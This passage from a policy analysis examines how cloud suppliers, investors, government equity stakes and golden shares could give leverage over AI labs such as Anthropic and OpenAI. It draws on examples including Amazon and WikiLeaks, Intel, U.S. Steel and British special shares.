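Anthropic's cloud commitments alone, at $475 billion, were 29 times its revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. But revenue is growing so fast that such ratios quickly go out of date. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that pace, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months.

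Very little of that revenue is guaranteed. At the end of June Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, enough to cover about eight weeks of the coming year's computing payments. It is trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would give it some of the security it has given its suppliers.

The company's cash is better protection for now. It totals around $249 billion, including the money the company expected to keep from the share sales.

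A rough stress test shows how long that might last. Suppose Anthropic permanently lost half its revenue overnight, leaving $34 billion a year. Its costs other than computing ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a noncash charge for donations. If it raised no more money, cut no costs and renegotiated nothing, it would burn about $59 billion in the first year and $106 billion a year after that, and would run out of money in a little under three years.

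Anthropic could cover the losses it described to the D.C. Circuit for years, and nobody has suggested that the Pentagon dispute could cost it half its revenue. The company was much smaller when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, with annualized revenue of about $14 billion, but it had just raised $30 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates that funding round to February 12, fifteen days before the ultimatum's deadline. Part of the money came from Microsoft and Nvidia, so two of Anthropic's suppliers helped fund the reserves that allowed it to afford refusing.

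Dario Amodei has said that the company plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay for them if demand falls short. That is sensible, but a dispute with a government could reduce demand and make lenders and new investors more cautious at the same time.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has announced larger purchases than Anthropic but has not published a comparable payment schedule. By early 2026 it had agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $138 billion from Amazon, and reportedly about $300 billion from Oracle. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, so at least some of the announced deals must have been less binding than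 they sounded.

OpenAI's suppliers have invested in it on terms similar to those of Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on conditions. Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed its chips, but settled for $30 billion of shares. AMD instead offered OpenAI up to 160 million of its own shares for a cent each, which OpenAI earns as it deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

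OpenAI therefore probably has less room than Anthropic to lose a major customer or investor, relative to its commitments. It has also agreed to let the Department of War use its system for all lawful purposes. This doesn't show that OpenAI agreed because of its finances, since its leaders may simply have thought the contract was a good idea.

Amazon now finances both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it lost Anthropic as a customer, it could offer some of the freed capacity to OpenAI, provided OpenAI could use the chips and pay for them. A lab's value as a customer protects it less when its supplier has another potential buyer.

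### How a government could use a lab's cloud suppliers

The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared contract worth up to $9 billion. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are among them. If a government cannot persuade a lab to lift a usage restriction, it could threaten to stop buying from the lab's suppliers unless they stop serving the lab. The threat would work on any supplier that values the government's business more than the lab's, whatever the supplier thinks about autonomous weapons.

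This would be an unusually powerful form of secondary pressure. A lab that loses a customer can borrow or cut costs while it looks for another, but it cannot serve any customers without computers. Having $249 billion in the bank would not help much if nobody would sell it capacity.

Hegseth threatened something close to this on February 27, when he declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling Anthropic computing power and from buying Claude.

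### Amazon and WikiLeaks

A cloud company has previously dropped a customer after hearing from a politician's office. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing a huge collection of US diplomatic cables. It moved its website to Amazon's servers because attackers were trying to knock the site offline. Staff working for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about it. Amazon removed the site on December 1, within about a day of the inquiry.

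Lieberman had no power to order this, and no court had ruled that WikiLeaks was breaking the law. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision and said that WikiLeaks had violated its terms of service, which required customers to own or control the rights to their content and not to use it to injure people. WikiLeaks may have violated those terms and Amazon may still have acted because of the inquiry, since a company that wants to drop a customer can usually find a suitable term. The timing makes it hard to believe that the call played no part.

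PayPal, Visa and Mastercard soon followed and stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which later said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. The website survived because WikiLeaks found hosts in Europe and supporters copied the site onto more than a thousand other servers.

The WikiLeaks case shows that officials can sometimes put pressure on a publisher through its suppliers without passing a law or threatening a contract, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to a large AI lab. WikiLeaks was a tiny customer and Amazon owned no stake in it, so Amazon lost almost nothing by dropping it. WikiLeaks could also move its website easily. Anthropic would find it far harder to move, but Amazon would also lose far more by dropping it.

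### What the cloud companies did in 2026

The three big cloud companies kept working with Anthropic after the Department of War issued the formal designation in early March. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay available to customers other than the Department. Google said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon told customers they could keep using Claude for anything except Department of War work, and offered to help move that work to other models.

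The suppliers passed some of the pressure on to Anthropic by removing Claude from the work the designation covered, without waiting for the courts to decide whether the designation was lawful. But they read the designation narrowly and did not cut off Anthropic's computing power. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a court order against the Department.

They also signed more business with Anthropic. Google agreed to its hosting contract in March, within weeks of the ultimatum, and Amazon agreed to its $110 billion contract in April. The timing suggests that they did not expect the government to punish them for supplying Anthropic.

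Money is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, while the Pentagon's cloud contract is capped at $9 billion, shared among four companies over several years. Amazon has other government customers, including intelligence agencies, so the Pentagon figure understates what it could lose. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's contract also accounts for about 19% of the services that Amazon's cloud customers have signed up for but not yet received.

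Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it another reason to keep the company running. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares were offered at $83 and briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when they passed $114. At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $200 billion, and cutting off Claude would have destroyed much of that value.

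However, a supplier with a large stake does not necessarily support the restriction. An investor with $200 billion at risk wants the dispute to end, and the quickest way might be for Anthropic to give in. Amazon's shares in Anthropic make it less likely to cut off the company's computing power and more likely to suggest a compromise.

The law may have mattered as much as the suppliers' investment in Anthropic in keeping them selling to it. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, and Anthropic argued from the start that he had no authority to ban all dealings with it, so the suppliers could continue without openly defying the government. It is hard to know what they would have done if a valid order had clearly covered computing power, but Amazon and Google would presumably have complied on their lawyers' advice.

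Having three cloud suppliers also gives Anthropic bargaining power with each of them. If Google raised its prices or attached conditions, Anthropic could direct new spending to Amazon or Microsoft, and both would welcome it. Switching quickly is harder, because good chips are scarce and moving a model to a different kind takes engineering time. The strategy fails completely if the government, which is a customer of all three suppliers, pressures them together.

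The government can do more to hurt these companies than cancel their contracts. Federal agencies have brought antitrust cases against both Amazon and Google, and officials influence export licenses, tariffs and the approval of new power lines for data centers. The cloud companies resisted one badly drafted threat in 2026, which is encouraging for Anthropic, but they might not resist a better-drafted one.

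### SpaceX, a supplier that is also a rival

In May 2026, three months after Elon Musk called Anthropic "evil", SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic one of the largest supercomputers in the world. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, and the supercomputer, Colossus 1, is a data center in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had built it to train Grok, a competitor to Claude, but Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that Grok did not have enough users to fill it.

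SpaceX is also a defense contractor that launches military satellites, and xAI had by then accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms for Grok. SpaceX had as much reason as any supplier to turn against Anthropic over a usage restriction. Yet it agreed to the deal about ten weeks after Hegseth's announcement, another sign that the announcement did not frighten suppliers much.

SpaceX's registration statement, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), set the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and confirmed news reports that either company could end the deal on short notice: "the agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days’ notice." But Musk wrote on May 28 that the lease ran for 180 days before the notice period, and that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic’s", as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX later added the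 guaranteed 180 days to its prospectus, according to The Information.

The two companies have since enlarged the deal and changed its dates. In its October filing, Anthropic describes two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027 or on the second until March. SpaceX therefore could not cut off the computing power without a breach until early April under the first agreement and the end of May under the second.

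Musk has claimed a broader right, writing on X that SpaceX could take its computers back if Claude did anything to harm humanity. Roytburg noted that it was unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. The clause would matter less from the spring, when SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without needing a reason. Until then, it could matter a great deal who decides what harms humanity.

Losing SpaceX as a computing supplier would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. Its filings do not name the provider of that capacity. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the same quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors noticed that the two figures match. If both figures cover the same computers, SpaceX, a rival, supplied about half of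 Anthropic's computing by cost. Its share of capacity would be smaller, because short-term computing costs significantly more than long-term computing.

Anthropic intends to replace its short-term capacity as its own long-term capacity arrives. But it expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional or cancellable commitments after September 2027, which suggests that most of the computers they cover will not be running before then. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic might have to ration Claude for several months in the middle of 2027.

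SpaceX would suffer as well. Anthropic provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and the next-largest customer, possibly several government agencies counted together, provided 16.6%, according to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. SpaceX would have to find someone else to pay about $37 billion a year for those chips, or use them for Grok. Most executives would not give up that revenue to please the Pentagon. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the other 20% to the possibility that Musk changes his mind.

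### Whether any supplier has asked for a change

There is no public evidence that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia or SpaceX has asked Anthropic to lift a usage restriction, or made money or computing power conditional on lifting one. Amodei reportedly discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, in the days after the deadline, while some investors were pushing for a calmer outcome. Jassy may have urged a compromise or only asked how worried he should be. Musk's remark about reclaiming the computers is the only public condition a supplier has attached to Claude's behavior. Under that condition, Anthropic would be penalized for allowing harm, not for refusing a customer.

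The lack of publicly known requests is weak evidence, because a supplier would make such a request in private and a lab would have little reason to publicize it. If the lab could guess what the supplier wanted, the supplier might not need to ask. The contracts from the spring of 2026 are better evidence, because Google, Amazon and SpaceX all committed computing power to Anthropic after it had refused the Pentagon, and Anthropic kept both restrictions.

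## Governments as shareholders

A government that owns shares in an AI company can also prosecute it or ban its exports. Amazon and Google have no such powers over Anthropic, though they can withhold money and computers. The US government took stakes in about 40 companies between the summer of 2025 and late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, although OpenAI has offered the government a stake.

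A government shareholder owns part of a company, usually on terms like those other investors get. If the stake is passive, the government collects its share of the profits but has no vote, or has promised to vote as the board recommends. If it can vote as it likes, it can help to remove directors, as any large fund could. A board seat often gives the government more influence than its votes do, because shareholders rarely vote on a usage restriction. A government's director could ask to see the contract, find out which executives have doubts about it, and argue for a change before anyone outside the company knew of the dispute.

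### Why a passive stake can matter

Suppose the Commerce Department owns 5% of an AI lab and has no vote. The Commerce Secretary phones the chief executive to ask why the lab won't sell to the military. If an ordinary fund with 5% made that call, the chief executive could listen and do nothing. But the Secretary also controls export licenses, and has colleagues who buy the lab's product or could open an antitrust case against it. The chief executive cannot be sure whether the Secretary is calling as a shareholder, as a regulator or on behalf of a customer.

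Most of the force of that call comes from powers the government has even without a stake. Hegseth threatened Anthropic when the government owned no shares in it. A stake adds a financial interest in the company's performance, which could help the company as easily as hurt it. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 5% stake was worth about $48 billion, so a blacklisting that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost a government with that stake nearly $5 billion.

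Officials might not notice the loss, however. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent and provide almost no way to record what comes back. The huge gain on the government's Intel shares appears in no budget document, and a loss would presumably be just as hard to find.

A government's financial interest in a company is more worrying for that company's rivals. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit from driving Anthropic's customers to OpenAI.

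### Intel

In August 2025 Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department. The government paid $8.9 billion, an average of $20.47 a share, below the market price. By July 2026 the shares were worth $42 billion.

Intel already expected to receive the money. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), $5.7 billion came from grants awarded under an earlier agreement, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The company described the shares as "a condition to the DOC's [Department of Commerce's] willingness to permit" the payments. That looks more like a threat to withhold promised money than an offer of new money, although the deal also freed Intel from most of its obligations under the old grant. About two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly called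 for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. The Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* counts Intel among several companies that gave up equity after officials threatened them.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, which gives the directors a reliable block of votes against unhappy shareholders. If a lab sold the government shares on these terms, the government would have to vote for the lab's directors even while they were refusing its requests.

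One exception lets the government vote as it likes on any proposal that would end or seriously damage the company's relationship with the US government. This could matter a great deal to a lab, because a shareholder resolution to stop selling to the military would probably qualify. The Commerce Department can also amend the agreement on its own to comply with future federal law, so Congress could make the government's stake less passive.

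The Department also received five-year warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. It can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At the July 2026 share price of about $97, exercising the warrants would have given the government stock worth roughly $18 billion more than it paid, at the other shareholders' expense. Because the warrants make it very expensive for Intel to give up control of the foundry business, they are the deal's clearest example of the government using equity to influence what a company does.

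Officials have tried to find customers for Intel, but there is no public sign that they have used the government's shares to choose its customers or stop it from selling a product. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Sebastian Mallaby recounts a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to press them to consider Intel's chips. An AI lab with no government shareholder could lose business if officials made similar calls to its customers on behalf of a lab that had one.

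### The Pentagon's suppliers

The Pentagon's best-known investment is in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's stock and became its largest shareholder, as the Cato Institute noted in *Uncle Sam Shareholder*. It also guaranteed MP a minimum price for ten years and promised that all the magnets from a planned factory would have buyers. MP stopped selling to China the same month.

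The government's shares probably had little effect on MP's decision to comply. MP had already halted shipments to China in April because of Chinese tariffs, and a ten-year price guarantee is worth far more to a mining company than one shareholder's goodwill. Reducing China's hold on rare earths was also the purpose of the deal. MP had no usage restriction to defend and gained a rich customer by complying, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to an unwilling company.

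In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, a defense contractor. The investment was to convert into ordinary shares when L3Harris listed the business on the stock market. As the main buyer of missiles that use these motors, the Pentagon could already influence what L3Harris made without owning shares. There is no public evidence that it used its stake to demand a different product or block a sale. Rival manufacturers have more reason to complain than L3Harris does, because they now bid for work from a customer that has invested in their competitor.

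### Forty companies and no single owner

By July 2026 the administration had announced 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion, according to CFR, which keeps the most complete public list. They covered nine quantum computing companies, although Roytburg found that some of those deals were closer to outline terms than signed agreements. In November Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, put the number of companies at 40 and called the stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy."

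"Control" overstates the government's power over a company like Intel, where it has promised to vote its shares with management. The complaint that it lacks an exit strategy is fairer. The Intel agreement lets the government sell after a year but doesn't require it to. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government sold its last shares in General Motors and the insurer AIG within about five years. Congress had also created a special inspector general to oversee those investments. The current stakes have no equivalent oversight office and are spread across at least four agencies.

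It can be hard to say who in government would use a stake in an AI company, or for what, because agencies may have different aims. The Commerce Department might want the company to export more, while the Pentagon might want it to drop a usage restriction. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* warns that without a clear purpose, structure and exit plan, stakes may lead to "rule by deal", in which one-off bargains serve particular political interests.

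The legal basis for government shareholdings is also unsettled. Of the agencies involved, only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest in projects abroad, has clear authority to own shares. Patterson and Mallaby describe a lawsuit arguing that Congress must authorize the government to own part of a company like Intel, and a House bill that would create a legal framework for such deals. Intel warned investors that a court could declare its agreement with the government void.

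### What politicians and OpenAI have proposed

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that giving the public a stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He said his administration would "look into" the idea (Beecher Local, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026). Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, in February 2025, but sixteen months later no fund existed to hold the shares.

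OpenAI had raised the idea of a government stake first. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) summarizes press reports that the company approached the White House more than a year earlier and that its executives had now suggested giving the government 5%. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman also floated the idea of other leading AI companies each giving 5%.

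Altman's stated reason is that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. Mallaby suspects that he also wants to show investors, before OpenAI goes public, that the government supports the company and will give it contracts. Both could be true. If Mallaby is right, OpenAI would be giving up shares in the hope of winning more government business, and the more it depended on that business, the more revenue it would risk by refusing the government later.

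The talks were at an early stage in July, and a deal might need an act of Congress. It was also unclear whether officials would ask for vetoes like those they hold over U.S. Steel. In early November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still discussed the 5% stake as a proposal, and neither side had announced an agreement by early December.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts, payable in enough newly issued shares to give the government 50% of each company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the government, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Whenever the company issued shares after that, it would owe the government an equal number.

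A commission of seven people would vote the shares and elect as many representatives to each board as the votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The bill directs the representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and regardless of what its status as a public benefit corporation required.

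These goals do not settle what a representative should do about a military usage restriction. "Public safety" could be a reason to keep the restriction, but one commissioner would represent "public safety or national security interests", and those two interests might well conflict in a dispute like Anthropic's.

The bill would also disrupt the supplier financing that pays for much of the industry. It would give companies 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else, and would forbid any firm with another line of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that would stop Amazon from owning shares in Anthropic unless it gave up its other businesses.

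The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Sanders was its only sponsor, and BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* showed no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, although Sanders could introduce it again.

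### How many votes a stake buys

In a company where every share has one vote, 5% of the shares carry 5% of the votes and 50% carry 50%. A founders' share like Anthropic's changes this. If it carries 50.1% of the vote, all the other shares together carry 49.9%, so:

government's votes = government's fraction of the voting shares × 49.9%

Class A shares carry 49.9% of the votes, so a government that held 5% of them would have about 2.5% of all votes, and one that held 50% would have about 25%. If Anthropic's founders were deadlocked, the votes of their special share would be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would double the government's influence.

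| Government's holding of voting shares | One share, one vote | Founders' share with 50.1% | Founders deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The figures assume that the government's share of the voting stock equals its share of the company. At Anthropic, Amazon and Google own about 28% of the stock, in shares that carry no general vote. If the government acquired 5% of the company entirely in Class A shares, it would hold nearly 7% of that class, and so about 3.5% of the general vote.

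Sanders's bill takes half of every class of stock and overrides any limit on how many shares a company may issue, so the 25% figure also would not seem to apply to it. Anthropic would apparently have to create a second Class F share and a second Class T share for the government. If each pair divided its powers equally, the government would have half of the general vote, and the founders' special share would carry only 25%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would need the commission's agreement to elect any of its four directors, and the bill doesn't explain how to break a tie between them.

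A government's power as a shareholder also depends on how the company chooses its directors. A majority of Anthropic's general vote would fill only three of seven board seats. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the whole board, so 5% of the ordinary shares would elect nobody. In an ordinary company, a government with 50% of the shares would win almost every vote, because all the other shareholders would have to vote against it to force a tie.

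It also leaves out the government's other powers. If the Commerce Secretary asked Amodei to loosen a military contract, Amodei would have stronger reasons to take the request seriously than the government's 2.5% of the votes. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and lifted them on July 1, without owning any of the company.

### Public oversight or political direction

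Public ownership appeals to people who dislike a few founders deciding how the military may use AI. Voters cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, but Sanders's bill would give them an indirect say, because the politicians they elect would choose the commissioners who vote half the shares. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* also makes a financial case, estimating that a $7 trillion fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

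Supporters of this kind of oversight see little value in a passive stake. The LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticizes the Intel deal as "ownership without governance", in which the state supplies capital but leaves decisions to management.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, fears the opposite. It argues that government directors would pursue political goals, that other directors might change their positions for fear of retaliation, and that companies would compete for the White House's favor instead of for customers. It also objects to one owner sitting on the boards of every competitor. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the representatives have the same instructions.

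A common owner seems to be the most serious problem for usage restrictions. In 2026 the Pentagon got different answers from different labs. If one commission held half of every lab, it could press them all to give the same answer.

The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be on both sides of the contract. As a customer it may want a restriction lifted, while as an owner it is supposed to decide whether the restriction protects the public. The commissioners' fixed terms would help separate these roles, but the Pentagon would still have many ways to make its wishes known.

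To share the gains, the government could instead hold non-voting shares, as Amazon does, and pay the same dividends to the public. Sanders would presumably object that he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Congress can do that by passing a law, which would also bind companies whose shares the government does not own.

### Money from Singapore and the Gulf

Foreign governments already own parts of the leading labs. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, also took part, as did MGX of Abu Dhabi and the Qatar Investment Authority. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Three foreign states, like Microsoft and Nvidia, therefore helped Anthropic afford its refusal, though the states presumably didn't intend to.

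In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. But by July 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, had told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, even though this would probably enrich dictators. In the message, which WIRED obtained, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

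Amodei also described how a small investor could gain leverage. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the funds no control, but he recognized that if Anthropic hoped for more money in later rounds, the investors would have some soft power and their requests would be harder to resist. He proposed taking as much money as he could get without conditions, and holding firm if the investors asked for something later.

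That plan works only if the company can do without the next investment. Anthropic now can, at least for a while. A lab that has to raise money every year is in a weaker position, even if its foreign shareholders have no votes.

US law limits what these funds can openly ask for. A federal committee reviews foreign investments in sensitive technology companies, and it looks more closely at those that come with a board seat or access to technical secrets. Foreign state funds therefore have good reason to stay passive. A Gulf government can still have influence as a customer or as a host for data centers.

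Washington has leverage over the funds too. Abu Dhabi needs American export licenses to buy advanced chips, and one of its state funds, ADQ, has invested alongside the US government in minerals deals, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*. To pressure a lab, an administration could ask Abu Dhabi not to invest in its next funding round. Nobody has publicly reported such a request. It would have little effect on Anthropic at present, but it would hurt OpenAI more because OpenAI still depends on private investors.

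## Golden shares: a veto with little or no ownership

The US government owns one share in U.S. Steel. The share earns it no money, but the government can use it to stop the company from closing a plant. The government's stake in Intel is worth billions of dollars but carries no veto.

A golden share is a special share or contract that lets a government veto specified company decisions while owning little or none of the company. Anthropic's Class T share, held by its trust, and Class F share, held by its founders, work similarly, but private citizens control them.

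People often use "golden share" more loosely. The American Action Forum's *AI*, for example, applies it to the government's direct equity stakes in general. The holder of a golden share can veto the listed decisions but has no say on others, whereas an ordinary minority shareholder can vote on everything put to shareholders but may lose every vote. Unlike a regulation, which binds every company of a certain kind whether or not it agrees, a golden share binds one company that accepted it, often because the government was holding up something the company wanted.

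A golden share differs more subtly from a national-security agreement, which is a contract the government usually requires before it lets a foreign company buy an American one. The agreement typically sets fixed rules, such as keeping a factory in the United States, while a golden share lets its holder decide each time the company asks for consent. The government can use both, as it did at U.S. Steel.

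A golden share gives its holder power only over the decisions it lists. A veto over moving the headquarters, for example, gives no leverage over a company with no plans to move. The holder also matters, because an agency that must give reasons and defend them in court is easier to predict than a president who can refuse without formal justification.

### What the U.S. Steel share covers

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in a deal worth more than $14 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025. President Trump approved it that June on the condition that the government receive a golden share, which the companies accepted to save the deal.

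The government received a single share of "Class G" preferred stock. According to media reports cited by Cravath, a law firm, the government cannot sell the share, which carries no economic benefit. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain actions, which S&P Global (2025) and Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) list from the company's charter. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) adds moving jobs abroad to the list, based on the company's own summary.

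| Decision that needs consent | Period |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | Until June 18, 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other plant | Until June 18, 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Through 2030 |
| Reducing or delaying about $10.8 billion of investment | Investment due by 2028 |
| Changing the company's name, or moving its headquarters or legal home | No end date reported |
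| Moving production or jobs out of the United States | No end date reported |
| Buying competing American businesses | No end date reported |

The share is perpetual, but several of the vetoes that matter most to workers expire. The vetoes also cover some decisions on trade and on buying raw materials abroad. If the company takes a step that requires consent without getting it, the step is void, according to a charter clause quoted in The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

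The charter gives the vetoes to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. At any other time they belong to the Treasury and Commerce departments. But the Associated Press article *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that the White House said the share goes to "whoever the president is". Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, thought the difference might be mostly symbolic, since both departments answer to the president.

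Five months after the deal closed, Trump gave the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and put David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, on U.S. Steel's board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

### Granite City

In September 2025, less than three months after the deal closed, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, probably in November. The roughly 800 workers would all keep their jobs and pay, and would keep the plant ready to restart, according to the Associated Press's *US Steel to end steel production at Illinois plant but no layoffs* (2025).

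Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the chief executive, Dave Burritt. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick said he would not allow the plant to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. Within days the company announced that it had "found a solution" and would keep supplying slabs, but it did not explain what the solution was.

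The government seems never to have issued a formal veto. The White House said it intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes the episode as an exercised veto that saved 800 people's jobs, but the claim about jobs doesn't fit the company's promise of no layoffs.

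It is also unclear whether the veto covered the plan. The charter restricts "idling" a plant but exempts temporary idling, and U.S. Steel maintained that it was complying with the agreement. A court might have agreed, but U.S. Steel must keep asking the same officials for consent until 2035, so it had little reason to sue them over one slab line. In practice, this let Lutnick decide what "idling" meant.

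This is good evidence that a government can stretch a veto slightly beyond its terms without formally using it. It is much weaker evidence that a narrow veto becomes general influence, because keeping plants running was close to the share's main purpose. Stronger evidence would be the government using the share to decide something not on the list, such as which customers U.S. Steel serves, but there is no public report of that.

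The company held contract talks with the United Steelworkers union in 2026. Labor experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) expected the share to help the union on subjects the list covers, such as moving jobs overseas. But the share doesn't stop the company from moving jobs to non-union plants within the United States, one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" under a president who isn't consistently pro-union.

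However, influence beyond the list would be hard to see from outside. The Harvard Law Review article praises golden shares for creating an "ongoing dialogue" in which a company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto. That also gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with the government on other matters. When asked about Granite City, U.S. Steel would not discuss the White House's account, but it called the Trump administration "a great friend to the American steel industry".

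### Britain and Portugal

Britain invented the golden share in the 1980s, when it was privatizing state companies and did not want foreign buyers to take them over. The government's special share in BT, created when the telephone company was privatized in 1984, protected a rule against anyone acquiring 15% or more of the company. The government gave up that share in 1997. It still has special shares in Rolls-Royce, which makes jet engines and submarine reactors, and in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. These protect limits on foreign shareholdings and rules on directors' nationality, and the Rolls-Royce share also covers some large asset sales.

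None of the three gave ministers a veto over whom the company supplied. When Britain wants to stop BAE from selling weapons to a particular country, it refuses an export license. In four decades, there has been no well-known case of ministers using these shares to dictate an ordinary commercial contract. This suggests that a veto over ownership can stay limited to ownership, at least when the government has other ways of getting what it wants.

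But governments have traded such vetoes for concessions. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1987, the British government threatened to use its golden share to keep BP from controlling the board. It dropped the threat in February 1988, after BP made promises about investment and jobs in Scotland.

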